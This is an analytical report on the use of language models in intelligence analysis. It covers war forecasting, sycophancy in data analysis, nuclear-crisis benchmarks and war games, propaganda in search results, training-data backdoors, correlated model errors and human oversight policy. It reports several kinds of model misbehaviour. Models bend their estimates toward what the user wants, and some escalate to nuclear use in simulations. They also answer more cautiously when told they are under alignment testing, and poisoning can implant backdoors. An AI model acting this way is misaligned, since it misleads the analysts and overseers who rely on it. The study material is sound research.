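The US and Israeli attack on Iran let researchers test AI models on a war that started after the models' training ended. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March 2026 and wrote 42 questions about what would happen next. For each moment, they gave the models news articles published beforehand and asked for an analysis and a probability. They counted an event as having happened if it occurred before they wrote the paper, so every event had at least a week to occur.

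On 27 February, the day before the strikes began, the models' forecasts differed on whether Washington might put diplomacy or sanctions first. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave heavy weight to reports of progress in the Geneva talks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated diplomacy as much less likely to come first, because the military build-up had become "a trap of Trump's own making".

Overall, the models were more reliable on economic and logistical questions than on political ones that involved signalling, unstable leadership or many actors. A plausible reason is that material facts limit what can happen next. When Qatar halts energy production, for instance, buyers have to find supplies elsewhere. An apology from Iran to its neighbours is harder to interpret from its wording alone, because Iran may want to end the fighting or only to divide its opponents.

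The study is weak evidence of accuracy, and it treats the scores as secondary to how the models reasoned. It uses turning points from a war that did break out, so a model that expected every crisis to escalate could have seemed accurate. A fairer test would include crises that did not escalate.

Some later information may also have reached the models. In an answer set on 28 February, Claude discusses the appointment of Mojtaba Khamenei as Iran's supreme leader, which the paper's timeline dates to 3 March. This might be because news sites often update articles without changing the original time stamp.

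### From benchmarks to intelligence questions

An agency would give a model secret reports as well as public information. A good score on ForecastBench doesn't show that the model can judge how much to trust a source who may be lying.

Officials also ask vaguer questions, such as whether A is becoming more aggressive. Someone has to turn these into questions that can be scored, and LLMs did this badly in Good Judgment's trials. They assumed data existed when it did not, and they wrote ambiguous rules for deciding the outcome.

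Long-range forecasts are hard to test. ForecastBench includes questions up to ten years ahead, but most of those settled so far had short horizons. The models that made the ten-year forecasts will be obsolete by the time the results arrive. When Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasters about a US–China treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres, one gave it a 1% chance and the other 2.2%. The estimates were similar, but both forecasters may have relied on the same history of failed treaties.

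Adversaries also react to what a government does, so an official may want to know whether A will attack B if the United States sends ships. Alexander reports that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions when FRI tested it about a year earlier. FRI is working on a new test.

Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose that 20 of 100 crises are grave and 80 are mild. The United States sends ships to 15 of the grave ones and 5 of the mild ones. The ships lower the chance of an attack from 60% to 40% in a grave crisis and from 4% to zero in a mild one. On average, attacks follow 6 of the 20 deployments (30%) and 6 of the 80 crises without ships (7.5%). Someone who saw only these totals might conclude that ships provoke attacks, even though they make attacks less likely in both kinds of crisis.

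To measure such effects, FRI is using the strategy game *Freeciv*, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play it again, which is impossible in a real crisis. If a country calls off an attack because an 80% forecast of war led its target to prepare, the forecast receives a bad Brier score of 0.64, even though it was useful.

Rare events expose another weakness of average scores. If an event happens 1% of the time, always saying 1% gives an average Brier score of:

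0.01 × (0.01 − 1)² + 0.99 × (0.01 − 0)² = 0.0099

That score looks excellent, but the forecaster never warns of anything. If 10 attacks occur in 1,000 cases, a better forecaster might give a 40% chance to 20 cases, 8 of which end in an attack, and a 0.2% chance to the other 980, which include the remaining two attacks. This forecaster's score is about 0.0068, an improvement of only 0.0031. The gap between AI and superforecasters in January 2026 was more than five times as large. Yet the better forecaster warns of eight of the ten attacks, with 12 false alarms. An agency should therefore count a system's missed attacks and false alarms as well as look at its average score.

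Events with no precedent are even harder to forecast because they have no obvious base rate. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, according to Alexander. AI solved one in September. A single miss like this is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, but Alexander counts it among repeated underestimates of AI progress.

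### Comparisons with intelligence analysts

AI is often compared with superforecasters, partly because of a claim that they beat professional analysts who can read secret reports. The claim comes from the Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) tournament, run from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies. Teams of researchers competed to get the most accurate forecasts of world events from volunteers who used public information. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped lead, won the tournament.

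In November 2013 the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius, citing an unnamed participant in the project, wrote that its top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average intelligence analyst with access to secret data. A later paper by Seth Goldstein and colleagues gave the claim firmer support. It compared the project's best method of combining forecasts with a prediction market on which intelligence analysts traded, and found that the method did about a third better.

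Much of that advantage may have come from how the forecasts were combined. In a 2022 review of the evidence, Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin noted that the Good Judgment Project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market. So although AI now equals superforecasters, it does not necessarily beat analysts by 30%. Still, access to secrets seems to have given intelligence analysts no clear advantage on these questions.

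A 2014 study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes, which scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports, is more favorable to analysts. The analysts were good at distinguishing events that would happen from events that would not, and their main fault was underconfidence. The forecasts came from the analysts' regular work, so the study is a better guide to their everyday performance than a forecasting tournament. No agency has published a comparison of analysts and AI on the same secret files and questions.

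### People and AI forecasting together

IARPA tested combining people and machines in its later Hybrid Forecasting Competition. One entry, SAGE, showed forecasts from statistical models to volunteers, then combined the human and machine forecasts. Over eight months, 1,085 people worked on 398 questions, and the hybrid system was more accurate than a comparison group without machine forecasts. SAGE predates modern LLMs, and many of its machine forecasts extended series of past data, which is not possible for most questions about a leader's intentions.

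In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues gave 991 people six forecasting questions and an LLM assistant to consult. The researchers instructed one assistant to follow good forecasting practice and another to be overconfident and neglect base rates. People with either assistant were 24–28% more accurate than a control group, which used a weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts. It is hard to explain why the badly instructed assistant helped. People may have gained from discussing the questions or ignored its worst advice. With only six questions, the result may also depend heavily on which ones the researchers chose. Without one unusual question, the well-instructed assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the badly instructed one by 29%.

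Neither experiment shows that adding a person improves the forecasts of today's best AI systems. Contests between people and AI may not show it either, because top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis, as de Neufville notes. To test whether its analysts improve a model's forecasts, an agency could record three probabilities for each question: the model's, the analyst's before seeing the model's, and the analyst's final estimate. If the final estimates score no better than the model's over several hundred questions, the analysts' changes are not making the forecasts more accurate.

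## Unstable, biased and manipulated judgments

A model's assessment of whether country A will attack country B can be fluent and correctly cited but still unreliable. The conclusion may change with the wording of the question, lean towards force or restraint regardless of the evidence, or rest on material that an adversary planted. Checking each sentence against its source would not reveal any of these problems.

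### Conclusions that follow the customer's wishes

An official who hopes for a particular answer can pressure analysts without giving an order. Intelligence officers call the result politicisation or "intelligence to please", which Directive 203 forbids. Language models have a similar fault called sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users or give them the answer they seem to want. Training on human ratings is a likely cause, because it rewards agreement if raters prefer answers that match their expectations.

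Earlier research mostly tested whether models agreed with a user's stated opinion. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tested whether a user's stated wish could change the result of a data analysis. They invented five years of prices for 50 hospitals, 18 of which went through a merger. The merger raised prices by 7–10% in three departments and had no effect in three others, so the true average increase was about 4.2% by the end. Because prices rose gradually, a sound but simple analysis of the whole period would find an increase of about 2%.

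Fourteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI analysed the data by writing and running code. A neutral prompt asked them to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. Another began "I want to show that hospitals raise prices", and a third asked them to show that hospitals do not. Google's models received each prompt 15 times and the others 30 times. The experiment was repeated with the same data relabelled as shop revenue, for a total of 2,160 responses.

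Allen and Peterson measured accuracy by how close a model's estimates came to the truth under the neutral prompt. They measured instability by how far the estimates fell when the user wanted to show no increase:

fall = (neutral estimate − estimate under pressure) / neutral estimate

If a model estimated a 2% increase under the neutral prompt and 0.5% under pressure, its estimate would have fallen by 75%. The most accurate models were often the easiest to push towards finding no effect. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all lowered their estimates sharply under pressure. Newer models tended to be more accurate but less stable, and the shop data showed the same pattern.

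Allen and Peterson suggest that a more capable model can analyse the data in a greater number of defensible ways and infer more from the user's wording, so it has more ways to reach the answer the user wants. Their experiment did not test this explanation. A perfect stability score also does not show that a model's analysis is sound, because a model that makes the same crude mistake under every prompt would get one.

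Allen and Peterson argue that a model could present its findings sympathetically without changing the estimate. This is their reply to the objection that "I want to show" is an instruction to argue a case, which a helpful assistant should follow. The reply is convincing for statistics. Intelligence reporting is usually more ambiguous, which may give a model even more room to reach the preferred conclusion, but nobody has run the same test on intelligence reports.

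Human analysts also disagree when nobody is pressuring them. In an experiment by Silberzahn and colleagues, which Allen and Peterson cite, 29 research teams analysed the same data and produced effect sizes from 0.89 to 2.93, on a scale where 1 means no effect. But an analyst under pressure from an official often knows it and can complain, whereas a phrase in a prompt may change a model's answer without anyone noticing. "Summarise the evidence that A is preparing to attack" may produce a more alarming draft than "Is A preparing to attack?", and the official who reads the draft may never see the prompt.

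### Different answers to the same question

A model's conclusion can also change even when the question stays the same. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI tested eight models on 151 nuclear policy scenarios. They asked each question five times and shuffled the options each time. In the crisis scenarios, the models could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons.

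A model's five answers all matched on only 43% of the crisis prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 24% of the prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The order of the options had only a small effect in these scenarios, so shuffling them probably explains little of the variation. Consistency did not guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

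An analyst who asks a model a question only once sees none of this variation. Asking five times would often reveal it but can miss rare answers. If a model recommends a nuclear threat 10% of the time, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that it will not do so in any of five attempts.

### Models in simulated crises

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had models play invented nations in war games to find out whether they lean towards escalation. As Jensen and colleagues summarise it, most of the models escalated, some started arms races, and a few games ended in the use of nuclear weapons. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

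Another 2024 study, by Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts. The study's own wording, quoted in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), was more cautious: the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and changed significantly with the scenario. All of these models are now well out of date.

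Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had three newer models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. The scenarios included a dispute over resources, a test of an alliance and fear of a first strike. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and a random "accident" occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more severe one.

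| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played 14 times, counting both sides when it faced a copy of itself, so Gemini's 7% is a single case. It was the only time a model deliberately chose all-out war. Both of GPT-5.2's cases resulted from accidents, although it had already chosen extreme actions. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side took a nuclear-level action, which could be just a threat, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

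GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Its win rate against the other models rose from zero without a deadline to 75% with one. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

The models' predictions of each other's moves are more relevant to intelligence analysis than the moves themselves. Payne found the predictions generally accurate, but some failed badly near a deadline. On the last turn of one game, Gemini predicted a conventional offensive because GPT-5.2 had repeatedly threatened more than it did, but GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of nuclear strikes. Israeli intelligence made a similar mistake in 1973, when it assumed Egypt's preparations for war were another exercise. A model that reads one country's history of empty threats could make the same error about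 its attack on another.

### From simulation to advice

These results do not show that a model working for an intelligence agency would recommend a nuclear strike. Payne's models played leaders in a contest with a winner and a loser, and some were told that the opportunity might not come again. No people played the same games for comparison. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial.

When Jensen and colleagues asked models to recommend an action in a single crisis, every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers. Payne's rates were higher partly because his games lasted about 16 turns on average, which gave players more chances to use nuclear weapons. A 2% chance on each turn would lead a given player to use them in about 28% of such games (1 − 0.98¹⁶), still far below the 64–86% he observed. Different models, escalating opponents and the pressure to win could explain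 the rest of the difference.

The models recommended nuclear threats more readily, in 8–22% of answers. In otherwise identical scenarios, their advice also depended on which country they were advising. They recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of the differences between countries may be justified, because nuclear doctrines differ. Some answers for China, for example, cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Without answers from human experts, Jensen and colleagues could not tell which differences were biases.

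A model's leaning in one area also did not reliably predict its leaning in another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use, but it was less willing to cooperate on arms control than five of the other seven models. That reluctance may be partly due to the multiple-choice format. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers and proposed conditional cooperation in all 14.

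Models may also behave differently when told they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to start a war. The 32 scenarios differed in the chance of success, domestic support, civilian and military deaths, and economic cost. The average answer was 20.7. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" reduced it to 7.3 and lowered every model's average.

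The extra sentence also changed which factor had the largest effect on the answers, from the chance of success for 17 of the 20 models to civilian deaths for 12 of them. A model that looks restrained in an obvious safety test may therefore be less restrained in ordinary use. This is not evidence that the models were hiding anything, because the sentence also suggests which considerations should matter.

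An agency would learn more by testing the system it plans to use, with its actual instructions, documents and search tools, and by giving experienced analysts the same cases.

### Planted material in search results

An adversary without access to a model can still influence its answers by publishing pages for its search tool to find. This works best on subjects that reliable sources hardly cover, which researchers call data voids. If only one side has written about a village near the front line, a search for that village returns that side's account.

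The best-known example is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. It mostly republishes material from others, including Russian state media, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers.

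A peer-reviewed study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disputed that figure. It criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for asking obscure ones, and for mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. In its own test of four chatbots in April 2025, 5% of 416 answers supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Nearly all these citations were in answers to narrow questions about details that mainstream sources had not covered.

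Two later tests found higher rates. The British think tank Demos collected 3,000 answers from five models about claims from a sanctioned Russian organisation founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, according to *AI Manipulation*, a page by Miller, a co-author of the report. In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) describes testing Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream outlets barely covered.

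| Test | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | Both well-known and obscure claims | 5% of answers supported a false claim |
| Demos | Claims from one sanctioned organisation | About 17% supported or amplified the claims |
| GDI | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | About 70% repeated the claim; Claude presented it as true in about 20% of answers and Mistral in about 34% |

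The choice of questions probably explains much of the variation. In August 2026 NewsGuard and NPR asked 30 questions based on recent Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods. The chatbots did well, but the AI summaries above some search engines' results did less well, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

GDI's difficult questions may be the most realistic for an intelligence agency, because analysts often need to know about small places and recent events, such as which brigade has moved to a border town. GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Some answers stated that it had, some attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry, sometimes with a warning, and at least one reported no evidence for it. Claude attributed the claim to the ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation.

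In the Demos results, about 31% of the answers used the organisation's claims without mentioning where they came from, according to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026). An analyst who received such an answer would have no reason to suspect that it used claims from a sanctioned propaganda organisation.

### Planted material in training data

An adversary can also try to get text into the web data that developers use to train models. Blocking a website keeps it out of future searches but cannot remove what a model has already learned from it.

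Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many malicious documents in the training data it takes to poison a language model. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and about 250 documents had a similar effect on all of them, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up only 0.00016% of the text in the largest training run, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

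The documents created a backdoor, a hidden behavior that made the models produce gibberish when they encountered a particular trigger. That is much simpler than making a model underestimate A's military preparations while its other answers stay normal. The models were also far smaller than today's best. The result shows that a larger training set does not by itself reduce the danger, but it does not show that 250 web pages could bias a leading model's political judgments.

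There is some evidence that propaganda has reached real training data. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council research group DFRLab, searched Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use. The archive held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab also gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening of a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model completed it almost word for word.

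This shows that the model had memorised the article, not that a chatbot built on it would endorse the claim. Most Pravda pages appeared after the model's training data ended, so DFRLab could not test their effect. A page's presence in the archive also does not guarantee that it gets into a model. The archive held nearly 10,000 pages from a site run by another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, but the model could not reproduce them. For some Chinese propaganda sites, the archive saved only empty pages because its software did not run the script that loaded the text.

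### Comparison with deceiving people

States deceived intelligence analysts long before language models existed, usually through a source the analysts trusted. Before the D-Day landings, double agents under British control helped convince Germany that the main attack would come at Calais. An Iraqi informant known as Curveball fabricated claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories, which contributed to the faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons.

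A model gives an adversary some new advantages in deceiving an agency. The adversary can often obtain the same commercial model the agency uses and test planted material on it until the deception works, which would not be possible with a particular analyst. The same material can then mislead everyone who uses that model with a similar search tool. A model may also lack information that an experienced analyst would remember, such as a certain ministry's past lies on similar matters, unless that history was in its training data or prompt.

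Classified files offer some protection because outsiders cannot publish material in them directly. But a double agent's false report could still enter them, and a model might then retrieve it.

### Why different models make the same mistakes

If hundreds of analysts use the same model, they share its faults. In a national estimate, agreement between several agencies normally makes a judgment more credible. That agreement should count for less if every agency used the same model to begin its draft, even if the agencies worked from different reports.

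Switching between companies only partly solves this. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

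Bias also affects systems in which one model checks another's draft. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself. The effect was often stronger when both models came from the same company.

In forecasting, Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 settled questions from Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly matched. If n models have errors of the same typical size, with correlation ρ and no general lean, averaging their forecasts multiplies the average squared error by:

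ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

Averaging three models with a correlation of 0.77 reduces the error by about 15%, and adding more models with the same correlation could never reduce it by more than 23%. At a correlation of 0.2, averaging three models would reduce the error by 53%.

Spiro reports that correlations among human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3, but comparing the models' correlations with these figures may be misleading. When an unexpected war breaks out, all forecasters who gave it a low chance are wrong in the same direction, even if they reasoned independently. The models were also old and could not search. Still, all three overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging their forecasts cannot remove a bias they share.

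Errors that models share may not spread to people. Spiro found no clear sign that the launch of ChatGPT had moved Metaculus users' forecasts towards the models' errors. But the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size, and Metaculus users are unusually skilled. The result also does not show how far analysts defer to a model.

### How well the remedies work

Asking several models is the most obvious safeguard, but a simple vote among them can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voted on legal questions and got 84.3% right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often missed the correct answer because the models that were wrong tended to choose the same wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts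 Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that choosing models for their differences removed some wrong answers, but that there was little diversity to exploit among 20 providers.

An analyst who queries several models may learn more from their disagreements than from the majority answer. If one model predicts an attack and four do not, the analyst can look for the report or assumption that explains the difference. Agreement is harder to interpret because the models may all have made the same mistake.

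Allen and Peterson recommend asking the same question in neutral, confirming and disconfirming forms to expose unstable conclusions. In their experiment, this would have revealed instability in many of the best models, but they did not test whether people who saw all three answers reached better conclusions. They did find that the most accurate models generally produced better analyses when asked neutrally.

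Source vetting has had mixed results. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 websites to exclude, the number of answers whose search results included those sites fell from 30 of 34 to one. But Claude agreed with the false claims about as often with the list as without it (10 of 34 answers in one condition and 13 in the other), plausibly because other websites carried the same claims. The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit.

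Excluding hostile media also deprives intelligence analysts of useful information. In September 2026 Reporters Without Borders criticised most chatbots for giving users access to Russian outlets under EU sanctions, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). But an analyst needs to know what Russia's defence ministry claims about Volnoye, even if the claim is false. When asked about the village, Claude handled this better than a blocklist would, because it attributed the claim to the ministry and noted that no independent source had confirmed it.

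## What "human in the loop" means for analysis

Officials often answer worries about unreliable models by promising that a human stays in the loop. The phrase describes who can stop a process. With a human in the loop, a step cannot proceed until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the step runs automatically while a person supervises and may intervene. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene before the step takes effect.

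These arrangements differ in what happens if the person falls asleep. Suppose a model writes warnings about troop movements near a border. If a duty officer has to approve each warning, none goes out, and real ones can be lost. If warnings go out unless the officer cancels them, the false ones go out too, so neither arrangement is always safer.

A single system can combine all three levels of human oversight. A model might rank thousands of intercepts a day with nobody watching, send alerts that an officer can cancel, and draft assessments that need approval. The agency could truthfully say it has a human in the loop, and listeners might assume that someone checks the ranking too.

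### Which loop the human is in

People can make decisions at several points between a question about A and a government's response. At each point, a model's output may already have determined something that the person deciding does not see.

| Where a person decides | What that person controls | What a model may still settle |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the sources | Which files the tool searches | Which reports it returns |
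| Framing the question | What counts as an attack, and by when | Which wording in the reports counts as a match |
| Checking the draft | Whether the text matches the cited reports | Which reports the draft leaves out |
| Releasing the product | Whether the assessment goes out, and to whom | The evidence and most of the wording |
| Taking the decision | What the government does | Much of what the decision-maker knows about A |

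Suppose 60 of this week's reports bear on whether A will attack B. Twenty point to an attack and 40 point to an exercise, for example by mentioning trains booked to take the troops home. The analyst's question contains the word "attack", so the search favours reports that suggest one. It returns 20 reports, of which 18 point to an attack and two to an exercise. The analyst reads all 20, checks every citation and judges an attack likely. A supervisor releases the assessment, and a defence official orders aircraft to the region.

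In this case, three people approved something, and the official was free to decide otherwise. But 90% of the reports the analyst saw pointed to an attack, while 33% of the relevant reports in the files did. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, published by the law and policy site Just Security (2026), questions whether people have meaningful control if they approve a system's final output without examining the data, assumptions and intermediate steps behind it.

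A human assistant could make the same bad selection, and analysts have always relied on other people's sorting. But an analyst can ask a human assistant what was left out, and the assistant may remember the trains. To find out what a software tool left out, the analyst needs a record of the search and time to look through it.

### When approval counts as judgment

A reviewer who approves a draft is exercising judgment only if they could have noticed a serious mistake and acted on it. They need time, access to the underlying evidence, competence, the authority to refuse and a real alternative.

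Time is the easiest of these to calculate. Suppose 20 reviewers each work one 12-hour shift a day and together face 1,000 items a day. If they do nothing else, the time for each item is:

(20 × 12 × 60) / 1,000 = 14.4 minutes

These numbers are illustrative, not actual staffing figures. If meals, briefings and handovers take up two hours of each shift, the review time per item falls to 12 minutes. If two people must also check every item, each has six minutes. During a surge, if 300 items arrive in an hour and ten reviewers are on duty, each item gets two minutes.

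A reviewer may need less than a minute to check whether a picture shows a tank. But if a draft cites ten reports of 500 words each, reading them at 250 words a minute takes 20 minutes. If a proper review takes 45 minutes, the 20 reviewers can complete only 320 a day, and reviewing all 1,000 items would take 63 people. The agency could instead spend an hour on each of the 100 most important items, which would leave about nine minutes for each of the others. But if a model picks those 100, the reviewers again depend on its selection.

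Sometimes there is too little time for human review, however many reviewers are available. If missiles will land in ten minutes, a country cannot use a warning that takes an hour to review. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a bill that would require human oversight of lethal AI-enabled weapons but exempt missile defence. People can still exercise judgment over such systems, but they have to do most of it beforehand, by deciding which sensor readings should raise an alarm and testing the system on past false alarms, because an officer who has ten seconds to press "approve" adds little.

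A draft is hard to check against its evidence when it relies on a secret source whose reports the reviewer is not cleared to read. Agencies had this problem long before AI, and one solution is for a colleague who has read the report to vouch for the sentence based on it. When a model writes the draft, there may be no one who has read the report. A cleared officer would then need to read it before the draft is released, or the reviewer should remove the sentence.

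The same bill would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for the first five years. That could be hard to apply, because even a photograph is a less independent check if a model picked it out of thousands.

Competence is hardest to define when the model is better at the task than its reviewer. An analyst who changes an accurate model's forecasts on instinct may make them worse. The reviewer doesn't need to be more accurate overall, but does need to know where the tool fails. For example, Just Security reports that in early testing, the US military's Maven Smart System identified tanks correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and only 30% of the time in snow. A reviewer who knew the system did poorly in snow could give those images extra attention. With an LLM, the equivalent might be a dialect it translates badly.

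Reviewers can also lose skills they no longer use. After five years of editing AI drafts, an analyst might struggle to write an assessment from scratch. A Senate bill by Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton would have the Department of Defense study how AI affects its staff's performance.

A formal right to refuse may mean little to a junior analyst who doubts a warning at 3 a.m. while a general waits for it. The procedure also favours approval if refusing requires a written justification and approving takes one click. An agency can check its records for signs that reviewers approve too readily. If 20 of 1,000 drafts have a serious fault and reviewers notice the fault in half of those, they should send back about ten. If they send back none, they are either missing the faults or approving the drafts despite them.

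It is also hard for an analyst to reject the draft without something to use instead. When an analyst finds a problem 20 minutes before a briefing, a flawed warning may be better than none. A short handwritten note with the best-supported facts would give the analyst another choice. Software that ranks military options can leave out alternatives. If it offers an official three ways to strike A's missile sites, the official can choose freely among them and never consider waiting a week for more intelligence.

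Even a reviewer who has all of this may approve something carelessly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on human judgment and autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the department last updated it in January 2023. The directive requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it requires rigorous checks of hardware and software.

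The directive does not require a human in the loop for every strike. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) explains that it covers some weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets while an operator can only override them. With such a weapon, a commander may exercise judgment mainly in deciding when and where to activate it. A defence official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that the department maintains in the directive that "a human operator has always been in the loop", but this goes further than the directive's text.

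The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected. The definition, as DefenseScoop quotes it, does not depend on how the operator selected them, so a homing missile would still be semi-autonomous if the operator simply clicked the first name in a model's list.

The directive also applies only to weapon systems, so it does not govern a model that drafts an assessment of A, even though that assessment can contribute to an attack. Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* warns that a partly hallucinated assessment could feed into a targeting recommendation that someone approves in seconds.

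CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software should itself count as a weapon system if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. That definition would bring some targeting software under the directive, but probably not a tool that summarises reports on A's politics.

It is unclear whether the directive has changed in 2026. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo to speed up the adoption of AI. The campaign group Human Rights Watch wrote in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) that the memo had "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment. That is doubtful, because the official who later spoke to NOTUS treated the directive as still in force. So did President Trump on 5 June, when he ordered an update to it in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

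The memorandum gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, but no new version appears to have become public by early December. In June, Senator Ruben Gallego had asked the department how the update would prevent friendly-fire incidents, including any caused by systems that recommend targets, and questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyze the risks (Gallego, 2026).

The memorandum calls for AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and correct it as needed. This is closer to a human on the loop than a human in the loop, which the memorandum does not mention.

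### Meaningful human control and the Red Cross

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained to Congress in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that the directive does not define "appropriate levels" of judgment. Some of this flexibility seems deliberate. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 version, told NOTUS that the document was drafted to adapt to new technologies.

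Many campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which became common in international talks on autonomous weapons. By 2016, almost 30 countries had discussed human control in those talks, mostly calling it meaningful, appropriate or effective (Common Dreams, 2016). These adjectives can lead to different rules. A commander might argue that very little human judgment is "appropriate" in an emergency, whereas "meaningful" suggests a minimum that applies even then.

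Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) asks for meaningful human control over all systems used in military operations, which would include many analytic tools. It calls for keeping their speed and scale within users' cognitive capacities, and it opposes life-and-death decisions that are automated in practice even if a person formally makes them. Two minutes to review a complex draft would probably fail this test. But the test sets no minimum time, so an agency and its critics could still disagree about whether 14.4 minutes is enough.

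The current treaty talks are narrower because they concern lethal autonomous weapons. Their draft text combines prohibitions with regulations and emphasises the role of humans. Human Rights Watch welcomed this structure on 1 September 2026 in its statement to the *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). A treaty on those weapons would not necessarily cover a tool that helps people choose targets.

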